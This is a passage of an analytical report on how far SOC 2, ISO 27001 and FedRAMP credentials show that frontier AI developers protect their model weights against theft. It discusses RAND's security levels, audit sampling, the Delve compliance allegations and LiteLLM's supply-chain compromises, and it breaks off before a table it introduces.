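# Security certifications and government authorizations as evidence of how well AI developers are protected

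## What the credentials are and how to weigh them as evidence

Security credentials are formal judgments by auditors, certification bodies or governments about how an organization protects its computers and data. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among them), cite several kinds: audit reports, certificates, government authorizations, deployments on government clouds, and defense contracts. Suppliers were using most of these to reassure customers long before large AI models existed. With AI developers, outsiders also want to know whether a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could steal the model itself.

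Such a thief would want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, explains that training demands vast computing power, data and research. Reported costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. By 2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably.

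### Why outsiders rely on indirect evidence

Developers publish little about how they guard their weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a recurring scoring of how much AI developers disclose, cites a count by Wang and colleagues covering the sixteen companies that made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, eleven of them had published nothing on how they were keeping those commitments. The index's own results for 2025 are better, with 8 of its 13 developers disclosing measures against the copying or unauthorized release of their weights. Part of the improvement came from the scoring itself, which prompted some companies to disclose more. A developer also gets credit for describing its measures, whether or not anyone has checked them.

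Companies have a good reason to say little about their defenses, since a detailed account would help an attacker. The index's researchers respond that the level of description they ask for reduces security little or not at all, and that Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information on security grounds, disclosed enough to earn this point. They may be right, but a general description leaves out a lot. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it is unclear whether leading developers use insider-threat detection, access controls or confidential computing, a technique that keeps data encrypted even while a processor works on it.

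Legislation has helped somewhat. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI reserves a similar freedom in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In extracts quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to summarize security audit findings publicly but says it may redact or summarize what it discloses about safeguards. Independent scorecards do not provide the missing information either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers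 on 37 indicators, including bug bounties and whistleblower protection, but none is specifically for weight security.

Auditors examine a developer's security from the inside, but their full reports rarely become public. Schellman, an audit firm, describes the SOC 2 report, the most familiar kind, as a restricted-use document for the company's leadership, its customers and their auditors, and some prospective customers, all of whom may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, from the accounting firm Sensiba, advises against publishing the report because it contains a detailed description of the company's systems and a matrix of its controls. A companion document, the SOC 3 report, can be shared freely. Journalists and legislators therefore usually have to rely on the fact that a developer holds a credential and on what they can infer from it.

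### Five kinds of credential

An attestation report is an accountant's opinion on a company's own description of its controls, which are specific safeguards such as multifactor authentication or a quarterly review of who has access. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC reports exist so that customers can judge the risks of a service they have outsourced. A SOC 2 report therefore concerns a service and the people who depend on it, and it may or may not cover the supplier's own secrets.

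A certification is an accredited body's confirmation that a management system meets a published standard. The best-known security standard, ISO 27001, covers the policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization decides what safeguards it needs and keeps them working.

In an authorization, a government decides that a product may handle government data at a stated level of sensitivity. The US program for cloud services is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. It sets Low, Moderate and High baselines, which are lists of required controls that get longer at each level. An accredited third-party assessor usually tests the product against the relevant baseline.

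In a government deployment, a model runs on a cloud that a provider, often Amazon or Microsoft, has set apart for government customers. The US Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level (IL), according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The model gets many of its safeguards from the cloud. The cloud provider, not the model's developer, operates these inherited controls.

A defense contract is a purchasing decision. It may include security requirements, and the work may require security clearances, which are government findings that particular people or a company's facility may handle classified information. The buyer is mainly interested in what the product does and in keeping its own data safe.

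### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Whether a developer is secure depends on the attacker. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against the matching class. The figures in the table are rough upper bounds for each class, and the last column gives one of the many safeguards RAND lists for each level.

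| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
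| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Outside production use, weights sit on a network with no outside connection |

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters when weighing credentials because SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still lose its model weights to a disgruntled engineer. SL3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates, because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

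The gap between SL4 and SL5 is easy to underestimate. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to thwart, whereas a state runs the kind SL5 is meant to thwart only against the handful of targets it wants most. The definition of SL5 is also more tentative, since a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of a standard for it.

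All of this rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also states that its lists of safeguards are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so calling a developer "SL3" is an estimate.

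A level also applies to a particular asset, so a company may protect different assets to different levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same five attacker classes to the research know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in conversation. They consider it reasonable for a company to aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

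### What to ask of each credential

The later sections apply the same four questions to every credential. The first is which systems, staff and sites the audit or authorization covers (its scope). RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a company's internal use of its models, the public service that customers use over the internet, and installations that another organization runs. An audit of the public service can leave out the research environment, meaning the clusters, code stores and staff machines on which a developer trains and studies models. Strong protection of the public service does not make up for a badly guarded research cluster that holds another copy of the weights, because a thief can take that copy instead.

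The value of a credential as evidence depends partly on which attackers the assessment assumed. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and finds eight of them probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. An audit designed around ordinary crime would not need to test for those eight, so a company could pass it with no defense against any of them.

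In private audits, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, though it doesn't make the findings false. Audits also vary in depth, and reading policies and sampling records is a much less demanding test than trying to break in. The outside test that RAND wants at SL3 involves an elite team with substantial funding and access to designs and code, and the team must also try insider attacks.

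Finally, a credential's value as evidence depends on what happens when a company fails. An accountant can qualify an opinion, a certification body can withdraw a certificate and an agency can revoke an authorization. But if a failing company can just fix its paperwork and try again, or if the failure is recorded only in a confidential report, outsiders will see the same credential whether a company's security is strong or weak.

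### How much a credential should change a reader's mind

A credential's value as evidence that a company has a given property depends on how much more often companies with that property hold the credential than companies that lack the property. The following calculation illustrates this, using only invented probabilities.

Take the claim that a developer has basic controls in place, and suppose that a reader starts out undecided, with a prior (a probability before seeing the evidence) of 50%. Suppose that a developer with basic controls holds the credential with probability 0.9, and one without them with probability 0.2, perhaps because the audit was lax or its scope narrow. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of basic controls once the reader learns of the credential:

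(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

The credential is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it is substantial evidence for the claim.

Now take the claim that a developer could resist a state attacker, with a prior of 10%. Among leading developers nearly everyone might hold the credential, so let the probability be 0.99 for those who could resist a state and 0.95 for those who could not:

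(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.099 / 0.954 ≈ 10.4%

The ratio is only 1.04, and the reader's opinion has barely moved.

The two results depend partly on which companies each calculation covers. The one for basic controls uses a mixed population in which 55% of companies hold the credential, while the one for state attackers uses a group in which 95% do. In the mixed population, the credential would also be slightly better evidence of resistance to states. If every company able to resist a state also has basic controls, and the credential depends only on those controls, the probability would rise from the 10% prior to about 16%. All of that gain comes from excluding companies that lack the basics. There may be few of these among frontier developers, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most might already follow the industry practices that make up the lower levels.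 It would be unwise to assume this, though, because Lisa Thiergart remarked in a talk titled *Security* that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

The absence of a credential can be stronger evidence than its presence. With the same invented numbers for state attackers, the probability that a developer can resist a state falls from 10% to about 2% if it lacks the credential, because almost every company able to resist a state would hold it.

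Several credentials listed on a developer's website may be little more evidence than one, because the audits behind them can overlap. Two independent credentials, each with a ratio of 4.5, would raise an undecided reader's confidence to about 95%. But if both auditors looked at the same controls on the same systems, and perhaps at the same documents, the second credential adds little and the reader should stay close to the 82% that one credential supports.

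If every developer holds a credential, the likelihood ratio is 1, because a developer is certain to hold it whether its security is strong or weak. The credential then gives no reason to change the estimate of any developer's security. It may still distinguish frontier developers from companies in general, but it cannot be used to rank them against one another. Any ranking has to be based on details that differ between holders of the same credential, such as the systems in scope, the control baseline, or the exceptions that an auditor noted.

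## Private audits: SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before a large customer will sign a contract. Both credentials are voluntary, and both let the company under review decide much of what its auditor will examine, so two holders of the same credential may have gone through very different audits.

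### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm judges a company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the company chooses which others to include. The security criteria include board oversight, risk assessment, access rights, incident detection, software changes and supplier management.

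The company first decides how much of its organization the audit will cover. According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023), the criteria can apply to an entire organization or to part of it, such as a subsidiary or a division. Management then describes the system under examination, including the service, the computers, software, staff and data behind it, and the main promises the company has made to customers. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider may "carve out" the provider's controls, which excludes them from the examination. Anyone who wants to know how well the provider guards its buildings then has to read the provider's own report.

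Management also chooses the controls, since the criteria do not define them, according to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). One criterion requires a company to remove access from people who should no longer have it. A company could meet it with software that closes every account within an hour, or with an email from a manager and a five-day deadline. The AICPA supplements each criterion with "points of focus", which are typical features of a good control. An earlier edition of the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) describes these as aids for management and auditors, and states that applying the criteria takes judgment. A company does not need a control for every point of focus, as the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) notes. This flexibility lets the same criteria serve a payroll processor and an AI developer, but it also means that having a SOC 2 report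 does not by itself show which safeguards a company has.

The auditor then tests the controls. According to the accounting firm EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria*, auditors evaluate how well controls are designed and how effectively they operate. A Type I report covers only design, on a single date, while a Type II report also covers operation over a period, usually three to twelve months. A company could introduce quarterly access reviews the day before a Type I examination and still get a good report. For a Type II report covering a year, it would need records of each quarter's review. Auditors interview staff, watch procedures, inspect records and sometimes repeat a control themselves. When a control operates hundreds of times a year, they usually test a sample.

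A SOC 2 audit ends with the auditor's opinion. A clean (or "unqualified") opinion means the auditor concluded that management's description is fair and that the controls gave reasonable assurance. A qualified opinion means the auditor found a serious but limited problem, and an adverse opinion means the problems were pervasive. A Type II report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. A report with several exceptions can still have a clean opinion if the auditor decides that other controls made up for them, so two developers with clean opinions may have quite different lists of exceptions.

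A SOC 2 auditor judges whether a company's controls gave reasonable assurance that it would keep its commitments to customers and meet the system's requirements. An AI developer's customers mostly care about their own prompts and files, so a theft of model weights that exposed no customer data might not break any commitment the auditor assessed. The confidentiality criteria can cover trade secrets, so a developer could include its weights under them, but a reader would need the system description to know whether it had.

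### What a clean sample leaves unknown

Suppose 400 people left a company during the audit period, and the company's rule is to close a leaver's accounts within one working day. The auditor picks 25 of them at random, compares each person's last day with the date their accounts closed, and finds that none were closed late.

If *k* of the 400 removals were in fact late, the probability that a random sample of 25 includes none of them is the number of ways to pick 25 people from the 400 − *k* punctual cases, divided by the number of ways to pick 25 from all 400:

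P(no late case in the sample) = C(400 − *k*, 25) / C(400, 25)

| Late removals among the 400 | Share of all departures | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 94% |
| 4 | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 5% | 27% |
| 40 | 10% | 7% |

The clean result is good evidence that late removals are not widespread. If there had been 40, the auditor would have found at least one 93% of the time, and with 43 the sample would still have come up clean slightly more than 5% of the time. The result is very weak evidence that there were none, because the sample would miss a single forgotten account about 15 times out of 16. The test is adequate for a customer who wants to know whether the company is generally careful, but someone worried about the theft of model weights has more reason to care about that single account.

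The calculation also assumes that the list of 400 is complete. If the auditor draws the sample from the payroll, it will contain no contractors. The test may cover the company's main sign-in system but not a separate key that gives access to a research cluster. Removing access on time also does not stop an engineer from copying files in the week before leaving.

If the auditor had found two late cases, the best estimate would have been that 8% of the company's departures, or about 32, were handled late. The report would list the exception, usually with a reply from management, who might have checked that nobody used the open accounts. The auditor would then have to decide whether the lapse was serious enough to qualify the opinion.

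### How ISO 27001 certification works

A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on the controls around a service, whereas an ISO 27001 auditor certifies the system that management uses to choose controls and keep them working. The current version of ISO 27001 dates from 2022.

The organization first defines the scope of this system, which can be the whole company or a few services. It then assesses its risks by listing what could go wrong, rating how likely and how damaging each event would be, and comparing the results with a threshold it has set itself. For each risk above the threshold, it can add controls, stop the risky activity, pass part of the risk to an insurer or another company, or accept the risk with the approval of whoever is responsible for it.

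An annex to ISO 27001 lists 93 reference controls, of which 37 are organizational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. The company has to compare the controls it has chosen with this list and write a Statement of Applicability. In it, the company lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why, notes whether each is in place, and justifies every reference control it leaves out. A business without offices could reasonably omit the controls on securing them. In principle, a company could also omit the control on preventing data leaks if its risk assessment showed no need for it, though an auditor would probably question that at an AI developer. A company cannot omit the standard's core requirements, such as the risk assessment, internal audits and management reviews.

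A certification body then audits the company in two stages. In the first, auditors mainly check whether the documents are complete and the company is ready for the second stage. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the system works as the documents describe. The company has to correct any major nonconformity, a failure that puts the whole system in doubt, before it can be certified. For a minor one, a plan to fix the problem is usually enough. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

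In an ISO 27001 audit, the auditors might sample a few of the 400 departures, but they would also ask who is responsible for removing access, whether the company's internal audit had checked this, and what management did about the results. If the company had already found ten late removals and fixed the cause, the auditors could count that in its favor, because a management system is meant to find and correct faults. Even with a clean result, the scope might have excluded the research cluster, or the company might have set its threshold for acceptable risk too high.

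An ISO 27001 certificate is often public and states its scope, but it usually runs to a page or two and describes no tests. A SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests in detail but is usually confidential.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI lists its credentials in more detail than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, shows which products each audit program covers, and its *Trust Portal* gives the dates and categories of its SOC 2 report. Anthropic lists its credentials on a help page about its commercial products and does not break them down by product.

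| Developer | Credential | Products named | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II | API Platform, Codex, and ChatGPT for Enterprise, Education, Healthcare and Teachers* | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026; all categories except processing integrity |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001:2022 | The same six* | The portal also lists certification to ISO 27017 and 27018, which concern cloud services |
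| OpenAI | ISO 27701:2019 | The same six* | Extends ISO 27001 to privacy |
| OpenAI | PCI DSS (payment card security) | Parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments | |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | |
| Anthropic | ISO 27001:2022 | The same | |
| Anthropic | ISO 42001:2023 | The same | A standard for managing AI |

*Two more OpenAI products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a platform for voice and chat agents), are each in scope for two of the first three programs.

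ISO 42001, the last entry, covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, AI risk assessments and lines of responsibility. It is not a security certificate, though it is easily mistaken for one. Anthropic (2025) describes its certificate, issued by Schellman, as independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing AI risks.

Both companies hold a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, so these credentials alone give no reason to rank one above the other. OpenAI publishes a more detailed list, but the audits behind the two companies' lists may be equally thorough.

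The scope of a credential can also change over time. An undated announcement on OpenAI's portal lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under its ISO 27001 certificate, while the status page of July 2026 lists at least six products. OpenAI describes the status page as identifying the products currently in scope, and the personal ChatGPT plans are not on it. Anthropic's page on its commercial credentials also does not cover its consumer plans, Claude Free, Pro and Max, and refers their users to a separate page.

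Neither OpenAI's product list nor Anthropic's list of credentials mentions training clusters or the storage of model weights. This does not show that the auditors skipped them. OpenAI's list has one row for each product, so it would leave out a training cluster even if an auditor had examined it. A developer can't answer an API request without running the model, so at least one copy of the weights must be on or near the systems that provide the API, and the auditor may well have tested who can log in to those systems. But a control that protects customers' data on a server may do little to stop an authorized engineer from copying the weights, and the developer may hold other copies on research machines outside the audit's boundary.

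A customer who obtains the SOC 2 report could answer some of these questions from its system description. The Statement of Applicability, which appears to be the document listed on OpenAI's portal as "ISO SoA", would show which of the 93 reference controls OpenAI considers necessary, but not necessarily whether those controls protect the research environment.

### The case for private audits

Auditors are among the few outsiders who regularly get to compare a company's security claims with its internal records. They can ask who has administrator rights and why, whether anyone reads the logs, how quickly staff install security updates, which suppliers can access the company's systems, and what happened after the last incident. A company that has never had to answer these questions may not know the answers. Auditors ask them again every year.

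Basic security matters even to someone mainly worried about sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need its rarest methods to break into a company that leaves old accounts open and takes months to install updates. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a developer can't reach SL4 without meeting the basics of SL1. Private audits cover many of these basics at companies that have grown very fast, where routine security work is likely to fall behind.

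A Type II report also makes it harder to prepare for an audit at the last minute. OpenAI's two most recent reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. If staff had stopped reviewing access rights in the autumn, they would have had to explain the missing records or forge them. The prospect of the next audit can also help a security team get money and attention for work that brings in no revenue.

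Auditors also have reputations to protect. An accounting firm that signs a false report risks lawsuits and the loss of its license, and a certification body can lose its accreditation. Frontier developers are famous clients, so a careless audit of one would seriously harm the auditor if a breach later exposed it.

A developer with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate probably has basic controls on the systems in scope. These credentials are much weaker evidence that its model weights are protected, because the audits are strongest at repeatedly checking ordinary procedures around a service. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors don't have to try to steal a model, although they will usually accept an outside firm's penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) as evidence.

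### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

Customers who rely on a SOC 2 report have no say in who writes it, and many never read it closely. *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, warns that organizations may accept reports without examining their scope, and that purchasing teams may care more about speed than rigor. If customers only check that a report exists, a company has little commercial reason to pay for a rigorous audit.

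The profession's rules deal with part of this problem. An auditor must be independent of the client in fact and in appearance, so a firm can't, for example, design or run a client's controls and then give an opinion on them. The auditor must also plan the tests and reach the conclusions itself. But the client still pays the auditor, and an auditor known for finding problems may lose business to a more lenient one. ISO 27001 certification bodies and the assessors whom companies usually hire for FedRAMP work under similar rules and have the same commercial interest.

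Compliance platforms also have an interest in how audits go. These companies sell software that collects evidence for an audit, supply policy templates and often introduce the customer to an auditor. An audit firm that gets most of its clients through one platform has a reason to please the platform as well as the client. Platforms sell customers a fast process, which a strict auditor would slow down.

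Lax audits reduce the value of the credential for everyone, including companies that passed a strict audit. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, lenient auditors raised the share of companies without basic controls that obtain the credential from 20% to 60%. An undecided reader who learned that a company had the credential should be only 60% confident that it has basic controls, down from 82%. A reader who knows that the auditor was strict can disregard most of this drop, so the auditor's name is worth asking for.

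### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and other credentials. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of fabricating compliance work for hundreds of customers (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The company denies this.

The author, deepdelver, claims to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with others. According to deepdelver, the platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, a ready-made list of ten risks and three simulated security incidents, all of which customers could adopt with a click. It also allegedly offered a public "trust page" of security measures before the customer had done any work, and more than half of the measures on deepdelver's own page were reportedly never in place. The most serious allegation is that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and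 conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed the reports without real checks. Two firms supposedly handled the audits of more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months.

The article also says that Delve first asked the author's company for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. When the company worried that the prepared material would not pass an audit, Delve's staff allegedly answered that no client had ever failed one. If that is accurate, the answer should have worried the company more, because an audit that nobody fails can't distinguish good security from bad.

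Delve replied on March 20 that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports. According to the trade publication TechInformed, it said that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers may bring their own auditor. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. He blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretenses and taken internal data. He also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard.

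The allegations come from one anonymous and plainly angry source, and Delve's account of a smear campaign could explain some of them. But the author gave details that other customers could check and published links to leaked documents. Kaushik's complaint that an attacker took Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet also implies that the spreadsheet is real, though not that the author interpreted it correctly. The remedies he announced included free re-audits, the removal of audit firms that did not meet Delve's standards, a halt to automation that interacted with audit work, and direct contact between customers and auditors. These steps suggest that Delve's software had some part in the audit process and that Delve had doubts about some of the firms in its network, although a company could take them purely to calm its customers.

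Inc. reported that several customers, including the software company Lovable, had announced they were moving to rival platforms. Another customer, Scape, argued in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Scape has an interest in this argument, but the logic is sound. If the allegations are true, the reports are worthless as evidence, but a customer's security could still be good or bad.

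The affair provides little direct evidence about frontier developers. The customers that deepdelver names in the article's opening, such as Lovable, Bland and Cluely, are much smaller companies, and the legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that such practices are probably not the norm. The affair is more relevant to the suppliers whose software AI developers and their customers use, many of which are young companies under pressure to get a credential quickly.

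### LiteLLM's two compromises

LiteLLM is one such supplier. Its software gives programmers a single interface to more than 100 AI models, and at the end of March 2026 users were downloading it about 3.5 million times a day, according to TechInformed. Companies often run such tools on systems that also hold their passwords and keys.

On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to remote servers. The company traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically when preparing new releases. The same attackers, or others, had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM later told its users that three weaknesses had made the damage worse: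 several processes shared one build environment, the release passwords were long-lived, and the company had not restricted itself to a specific version of Trivy. The outside research firm FutureSearch noticed the attack after a bug in the malware caused a crash.

When the attack took place, LiteLLM was advertising SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 credentials that it had likely obtained with Delve's help, judging by press reports. TechCrunch reported the Delve connection on March 26, according to TechInformed. DigitalToday, a Korean news site relaying a later TechCrunch report, wrote that LiteLLM had hired Delve for two certifications. *LiteLLM + Vanta*, the company's March 30 announcement by Dholakia, does not mention Delve. LiteLLM will repeat both certifications with Vanta, a rival of Delve, and is looking for independent auditors, according to the announcement.

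A diligent auditor might have raised the three weaknesses, since the SOC 2 criteria cover suppliers, access and changes to software. But the company chooses its own controls, and an honest auditor could have tested a reasonable-looking set without asking which version of a scanner the release process would accept. The weaknesses therefore don't establish that poor auditing caused the compromise.

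Later events support this more cautious reading. LiteLLM hired outside specialists to audit its main product, rebuilt its release process and began offering rewards for reporting flaws. By early September it also had a new SOC 2 Type II report, which LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated. On October 21, 2026, the company's own release process built, signed and published another malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the security improvements made after March had not prevented it.

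Nobody has publicly disputed the second audit the way deepdelver disputed Delve's work, yet the company suffered a second, similar attack within seven months. One company's experience can't show how well SOC 2 works in general, and the auditor may have tested the release process only lightly or not at all. Customers who obtain the new report can check this in its system description and list of tests, and would need to before treating the report as evidence about the next release.

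## FedRAMP authorization for AI products

FedRAMP, the US government's program for cloud services, gives companies less choice over their security controls than a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit, in which they choose many of their own. The government publishes the requirements, officials review the results, and the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website, lists approved products. But the program exists to protect the government's data, which does not include an AI developer's model weights.

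### The traditional route

Before FedRAMP, each federal agency vetted cloud services for itself. The Office of Management and Budget set up the program in 2011 so that agencies could share one assessment, and the General Services Administration runs it. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 300 authorized services in April 2023. The 24 major agencies had used FedRAMP authorizations 1,478 times.

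An assessment starts with the sensitivity of the data. If a leak, corruption or loss of the data would do an agency limited harm, the product has to meet the Low baseline. Serious harm requires the Moderate baseline, and severe or catastrophic harm requires High, which is typical of law enforcement and health systems. FedRAMP draws the controls in each baseline from SP 800-53, a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The High baseline has more than 400 controls, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. About 76% of the uses that GAO counted were at Moderate and 17% at High.

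The FedRAMP impact level does not depend on the value of the model. An agency that uses a chatbot only to draft press releases might need just the Low level, even if the chatbot runs on a very valuable model.

On the traditional route, the provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it and writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets the required controls. It hires a third-party assessor, who plans the tests with the agency's input, runs them and reports the weaknesses. The provider then writes a plan to address them. Officials at the sponsoring agency review the whole package and, if they accept the remaining risk, issue an authority to operate. FedRAMP's own staff check the assessor's work before they list the product as authorized. Another agency can reuse the package, but it has to issue its own authority to operate. After authorization, assessors return periodically, and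 the provider has to report security incidents.

A FedRAMP authorization on this route is better evidence than a SOC 2 report in two respects. Products at the same level are assessed against the same list of controls, so a company can't pick easier ones, and government officials read the results before the product is authorized. But the provider still hires and pays the assessor, and an agency can authorize a product with known weaknesses if it accepts the risk.

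### The 20x route and the rules of 2026

In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. A provider addresses a few dozen Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does, instead of describing its controls one by one. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), the version for the second pilot phase, includes phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for all users, automatic action against privileged accounts that behave suspiciously, and an inventory that software can generate in real time. Each indicator can correspond to many entries in the old control catalog, SP 800-53. For example, FedRAMP links the indicator on giving accounts only the access they need, and only when they need it, to 38 entries.

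For each indicator, the provider records its goals, the criteria for passing or failing, the systems it will check, and how often software or staff will check them. FedRAMP wants software to do as much of the checking as possible.

Automated checks can solve the sampling problem in SOC 2 audits, since a program can compare every account with the staff list daily. It would find even a single forgotten account if the staff list and the account inventory are complete.

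In other ways, 20x is closer to SOC 2 than the traditional route was. The provider writes the pass and fail criteria, and many indicators require only that it "persistently review the effectiveness" of, for example, its training or incident procedures, so two providers could address the same indicator with very different rigor. Participants in the second pilot phase also had to show only "significant progress" on the indicators before they submitted their packages.

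A 20x provider doesn't need an agency sponsor. It can take the Program path, which FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) describes as separate from certification through an agency. This removes an obstacle, since providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. It also means that FedRAMP can list a product before any agency has examined it for a particular use. Each agency still has to decide for itself whether to use the product.

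From August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority on this route to conversational AI services for everyday use by federal workers, on the recommendation of its board and the government's council of chief information officers. To qualify, a service had to offer features such as single sign-on and role-based access, keep customers' data separate, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed a place on GSA's purchasing schedule and either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. Priority meant an earlier review and extra help from FedRAMP, so it is more evidence of demand for a product than of unusually good security.

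In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced its scattered requirements with the Consolidated Rules for 2026. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP announced that 20x was no longer a pilot and set an end date for new applications on the traditional route, now called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The new rules shorten the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

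Under the new rules, FedRAMP calls its decision a "certification", although developers still usually say "authorization", and classes A to D replace Low, Moderate and High. Class C, which the Marketplace equates with Moderate, is for common services that a whole agency might use, according to ExecutiveGov. Class D corresponds to High, and FedScoop reports that FedRAMP plans to start a 20x pilot for it in the first half of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). Until then, a developer that wants High has to use the traditional route or build on someone else's authorization.

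### Which of a developer's systems the scope rule covers

The Consolidated Rules define what an assessment must include. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data its service handles. The provider itself sets and maintains the boundary of the assessment and documents it in its package. FedRAMP wants the boundary to be narrow enough to avoid needless review of components that don't affect the service's security.

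The table applies the rule to places where an AI developer might keep weights or the means of accessing them. The developers' packages are not public, so the results are an interpretation of the rule's wording, and a provider or its assessor could reach different results.

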